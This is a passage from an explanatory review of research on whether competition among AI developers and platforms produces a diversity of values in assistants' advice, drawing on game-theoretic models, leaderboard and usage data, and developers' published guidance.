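*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) derives a general condition for two firms choosing between two options. The firms choose differently only if the gap between the shares of users each option satisfies is at most a third of the share satisfied by exactly one option. In the first game, the gap is 35 points and the limit is about 28 (a third of 85), so both firms choose A. If B satisfied 35% of users, the gap would be 25 points and the limit about 32, so the firms would choose differently. In the paper's experiments, firms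 usually chose differently, and a few firms were enough to serve as many users as possible.

Those experiments used prediction tasks with right answers. Users went to a firm that predicted correctly for them, and each firm could take its rivals' predictions into account. Someone who asks whether to turn down a job for the sake of a sick parent can't check the advice that way, so firms may gain much less from serving people with a minority outlook well.

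### People competing with the same tools

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, modeled competition among people who produce content with AI tools, such as marketers and artists. In the model, a tool ranks the possible answers. A producer can change the prompt or the temperature to spread their choices more evenly over the list, but can't change its order.

In his simplest example, answer A is worth 3 and answer B is worth 2, and two producers who give the same answer share its value. If each producer picks A at random with probability p and B otherwise, a producer earns 3(1 − p/2) on average from A and 2(1 − (1 − p)/2), or 1 + p, from B. The two are equal at p = 4/5, so neither producer then gains by changing.

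The answers that at least one producer supplies are then worth 3.6 on average. If both always chose A, the figure would be 3. If both choose A with the same probability p, the highest possible average is 3.8, at p = 3/5. Competition therefore adds variety, but less than would be best for everyone, because each producer ignores the loss it causes the other by duplicating an answer.

Raghavan proves that this pattern holds generally. More producers, or a harsher penalty for duplication, make the answers more varied, but never more varied than is best overall. The best possible total is at most twice the total under competition. When producers share customers equally, each answer's share of output approaches its share of demand as the number of producers grows. In the game with 60% and 25%, about 71% of answers would be A and 29% B.

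He also lets producers choose among tools, and proves that when many producers compete, the tool that is best for a lone producer can attract fewer users than a weaker one. To test this, he had six small open models play Scattergories, a word game in which players might have to name a fish beginning with S. Under the usual rules only unique answers score, but in his main tests players who gave the same answer shared the point.

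At their best settings, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%, so a lone player should choose Llama. In larger games, most players did better with Phi-3.5. Raising the temperature made both models' answers more varied, but many of the answers this added for Llama were invalid. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive tuning may have improved its first choice but worsened the rest of its list, though he warns against drawing general conclusions from such a narrow test.

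In a second test, producers used four image generators to make app icons from written descriptions, and the producer whose image came closest to the real icon won the customer. The generator that was closest on average didn't take the whole market, and as the number of producers grew, they spread across more generators.

These results depend on the tools ranking answers differently, as they did in the word game. Raghavan ran each model with 33 combinations of prompt and temperature, and a clustering program correctly grouped all the results by model. But when nearly every leading assistant compares time to a river, a copywriter who wants a fresh metaphor gains little by switching.

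For competition to encourage variety, duplication must also hurt the producer. Raghavan gives the example of a teacher who uses an AI tool to write homework. It doesn't matter if another teacher sets the same problems, unless someone posts the solutions online. Personal advice is like homework whose solutions haven't been posted, because a person deciding whether to move closer to a parent is no worse off if a stranger receives the same recommendation. This kind of competition therefore gives developers a reason to vary the slogans and pictures their models produce, but much less reason to vary the values behind the advice.

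### Companies with the wrong aims can still serve a user

Competition might help users even if no assistant shares their aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, proved that, under certain conditions, a user choosing among several companies' assistants can do about as well as with one that has exactly the right aims. The main condition is that the user's aims are a positive mix of the companies' aims. In symbols, there must be weights w_i, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

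|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here U_i is how much company i likes the outcome, u is how much the user likes it, and ε is a small allowed error.

In their example, a doctor consults assistants made by drug companies. Suppose drug X would do a patient 6 units of good and drug Y would do 5. X's maker adds 2 units for selling its own drug, so it values X at 8 and Y at 5. Y's maker does the same and values X at 6 and Y at 7. Averaging the two valuations gives 7 for X and 6 for Y, so the biases cancel and the one-unit gap in the patient's benefit remains.

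The same condition is easy to check when aims have only two parts, here the weights on independence and family, in that order. Suppose a user weighs both equally, at (1, 1), while one company's aims are (1, 0.2) and another's are (0.2, 1). Adding five-sixths of each company's aims gives (1, 1), so the condition holds. If the second company's aims are (1, 0.3) instead, the condition fails, because any mix whose first number is 1 has a second number between 0.2 and 0.3.

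Suppose all the assistants give advice that neglects family. A company could offer advice that gains the user 2 units for family and loses 1 for independence, leaving the user 1 unit better off. If one company weights independence and family at (1, 0.2) and another at (0.2, 1), the first would lose 0.6 by offering this advice, but the second would gain 1.8, so it offers the advice and the user switches to it. If the weights were instead (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.3), the companies would lose 0.6 and 0.4, so neither would have any reason to offer the advice, even though the user would welcome it.

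The core of the proof is that if the user's aims are a positive mix of the companies' aims, anything that helps the user must help at least one company. Similarity among the companies removes this guarantee, and adding more similar companies doesn't restore it. A hundred companies with aims between (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.3) would neglect family as much as two would.

Collina and colleagues prove versions of the result for a user who consults every assistant, for one who sometimes chooses imperfectly, and for one who tries them all and keeps the best. The last version assumes that the user knows how useful each assistant would be to them on average, which is hard to know when they want advice about rare decisions.

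They also tested whether the condition is realistic. In one experiment, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios. They had a model reword the prompt up to 100 times and treated each version as a rival assistant. The best mix of these assistants matched the stand-in's judgments much better than any single assistant. They found the same with film ratings and with opinion polls that both people and language models had answered.

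The best mix of assistants was almost certain to match the user better than the best single assistant, because putting all the weight on one assistant counts as a mix, so the best mix can never do worse. The size of the improvement is more informative, but in the first experiment it depends on the assistants' errors pointing in different directions, as they tend to when someone rewords a prompt at random. For example, if a user is at 0 on some scale of values, assistants at −1, 0.5 and 2 can be mixed to match the user exactly, but no mix of assistants at 1, 1.5 and 2 can get closer than 1.

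Real models may be more like the second group, since the leading models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way on values. The polling experiment is better evidence because it used real people and separately developed models. On a wide range of its questions, the mixes came closer to people's opinions than any single model did.

### One assistant for everyone, or one for each user

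The guarantee is harder to secure when users want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that can treat each user differently, for example by remembering past conversations, with companies that must offer everyone the same assistant, for example by releasing a model that anyone can download.

Their proof of the difference uses two companies and two users. Each company knows which of many options is right for the users, who without that information would take a safe but much worse fallback. In simplified numbers, company 1 earns 1 point if user 1 picks the right option and 3 points if user 2 takes the fallback. Company 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped.

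If each company must offer all users the same assistant, both companies can settle on telling users nothing. Both users then take the fallback, and each company earns 3 points. A company that revealed the right option would reveal it to both users and earn only 1. With personalised assistants, company 1 can tell user 1 alone and earn 4. Company 2 then loses its 3 points and does best by telling user 2. Competition for individual users has forced the companies to tell both users the right option, and each company earns 1 point instead of 3.

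Public assistants can still serve everyone under the stricter condition that each company's aims are a positively weighted mix of its users' aims. One version of this result also requires that a company can offer a single assistant that is best for every user, for example by revealing all it knows. A new user with unusual aims can upset a market of public assistants, but existing users keep their guarantee if the assistants are personalised.

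The researchers tested both conditions on polling data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. The looser condition held approximately, and the fit improved as they added models, although some groups remained harder to match. Errors for the stricter condition were about 40% larger.

Personalisation could therefore give users different advice even if the companies' default assistants stay alike. Current models seem capable of this, since those tested by Huang and colleagues usually picked the option that matched a value when told which value to use. But these theorems are about users getting what they already want. Someone who wants to hear an outlook they hadn't considered needs an assistant that doesn't simply adapt to them.

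### A new model can make choices narrower

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a design app, and that company chooses the model. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) studied this arrangement in *Market Games for Generative Models*. In their game, platforms choose from a pool of models, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. A platform's payoff depends on how many users it attracts and how well its model serves them.

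In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. With two models available, the platforms choose different ones, and the average quality for users is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and the average falls to 0.84. The table gives the paper's scores for the original models and invented scores for the third that produce this result.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
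|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Second model | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| New model (invented scores) | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Before the new model arrives, one platform serves group 1 at 0.90 and the other serves group 2 at 0.80. The new model serves group 1 better than the first platform's model does. The second platform could keep its current model and group 2, for a payoff of 0.40 (half the users times 0.80). But it earns 0.42 by adopting the new model and sharing both groups with the first platform, so it switches. Group 1 gains a little, but group 2 loses more. Although each platform made a sensible choice, users now have one model instead of two.

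Wei and colleagues also show that a large majority can draw every platform to the same model. Let ρ be the smallest lead that one model has with the majority, and Γ the largest difference in quality between it and any other model for everyone else. All platforms can settle on that model if the majority's share of users is at least

1 − 1 / (1 + 2Γ/ρ)

The threshold is two-thirds if ρ and Γ are equal, and 80% if the lead with the majority is half as large as Γ. Competition can therefore leave a sizeable minority without a platform that suits it.

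### What has happened to abilities and usage

The best market evidence is about models' ability. LM Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings for each model in categories such as coding and creative writing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tracks these ratings in eight categories from 2024 to September 2026.

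Performance has converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth shrank by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. On the standard scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Developers also tended to improve most where they were weakest. When a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points more there.

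To find out whether developers kept distinct strengths, the researchers subtracted each developer's overall rating and each category's average from the developer's rating in that category. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the remainder was either positive in every quarter or negative in every quarter. For example, Cohere's models were consistently better at creative writing than their overall rating suggested. These differences grew at first but later shrank.

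Raman and colleagues compared different developers' residuals and found little sign of a profile common to all, but their method could hardly have detected one. Votes only rank models against one another, so if every company concentrated on coding, none would look unusual at it. Subtracting the category averages removes any remaining common pattern. The result shows that developers have different relative strengths, but not how much their models have in common.

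Their theoretical model helps explain how both outcomes can arise. In it, companies invest in several abilities and compete on a common scoreboard. In one example, each of two companies has an ability that it can develop four times as effectively as its rival can, and each invests only in that ability. In another, one ability counts for 65% of the score, and the companies end up with almost identical profiles even though they develop models in very different ways and invest in different things. A common scoreboard can therefore make rivals alike without any copying, and the same can happen with style or outlook if voters reward a particular one.

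Customers are also using a wider range of models. Raman and colleagues calculated the effective number of developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, as 1 divided by the sum of the developers' squared market shares. This number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Some of OpenRouter's traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically.

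*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same service, suggests that customers treat rival models as different products. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell, but usage of DeepSeek's models and GPT-4o did not obviously change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost less and scored higher on a coding test. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have qualities that the tests don't measure, but that its brand or its fit with coding tools could also explain customers' loyalty.

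He also found that two popular coding apps and two chat apps each used several models. Each user may still keep to one model, so this doesn't show that individual people consult several assistants. OpenRouter's traffic comes disproportionately from programming and from chats with fictional characters, and it leaves out people who use ChatGPT and similar apps directly.

Those people may find it harder to switch. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, argues that bundling with other products, switching costs and trust protect established companies even when a rival's model is nearly as good. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Zhipu, which depends on its own models, fell by 35.1% over two days, while shares in the conglomerate Alibaba fell by 0.7%. Taboga cautions that other news also moved prices then. If he is right,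 a company can keep customers who dislike its assistant's outlook, so it has less pressure to change.

### Do developers compete on values?

None of this market evidence measures values. Two companies' models could differ in coding ability and still give the same advice about leaving a job, and a customer might use three models because they differ in price and speed.

Developers don't seem to compete much through their written guidance for models either. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both call for honesty, respect for users' choices, and balance on contested political questions, and both let business customers adjust the assistant within limits. They differ more in approach. OpenAI relies more on specific rules and an explicit order of authority, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. This is consistent with the different priorities that Zhang, Sleight and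 colleagues found in forced trade-offs, but the companies may not use differences that appear in hard cases to attract customers.

xAI is the clearest exception, because it markets Grok on its outlook. In terms of the first game, it claims to offer answer B. But the small Grok model in the IssueBench study took nearly the same political stances as its rivals, so marketing is poor evidence of what users receive. It may be easier to advertise an outlook than to train one.

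Government rules push models to be more alike within a country and less alike between countries. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", which may help explain why rival Chinese models wrote similarly about Chinese politics. In July 2025, an American executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Companies that want those contracts have a common reason to avoid visible partisanship, although they may disagree about what neutrality means.

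Business customers may have a similar effect. A bank or an airline that gives its clients an assistant has little reason to want one with a strong outlook, and could lose a lot if it offends people. A company could instead sell to customers who want a particular outlook, such as a religious school or a campaign group. Anyone can adapt a downloadable model for such a group without persuading a large developer to change its default, so the cost of adapting it may matter more to the group than the number of leading developers.

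### What a market test would need

To test whether competition gives customers a choice of values, researchers would have to separate values from everything else customers buy. They could tune one model into two versions that match in ability, speed and price but differ in how much weight their answers give to independence and to family. They would offer both versions to the same people for several months and record which one each person kept. Half the participants would read a short description of the difference, and the other half would have to notice it themselves.

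Users could take a long time to discover that two assistants have different values. If the assistants disagree on 10% of personal dilemmas, someone who puts five dilemmas to both has only a 41% chance of seeing them disagree (1 − 0.9⁵). If only participants who are told about the differences choose by values, the market's problem is that users can't see how the assistants differ. If neither informed nor uninformed participants choose by values, developers have little to gain from offering a different outlook.

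Usage records could test outside the laboratory whether values matter to people when they choose a model. When a company withdraws a model, users who care about its values should move to the assistant that gives the most similar advice, even when another is closer in price and ability. Researchers would need records of individual people's choices from the companies' own apps, and many repeated answers from each model to measure its values.

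Researchers would also need to watch how developers respond. A company that gains customers with a distinctive outlook might attract imitators, making the market more uniform again, or it might lead rivals to specialise.

Finally, the study would have to include people who don't use any assistant. Someone whose outlook no company serves may have given up on assistants and would not appear in records of satisfied customers.
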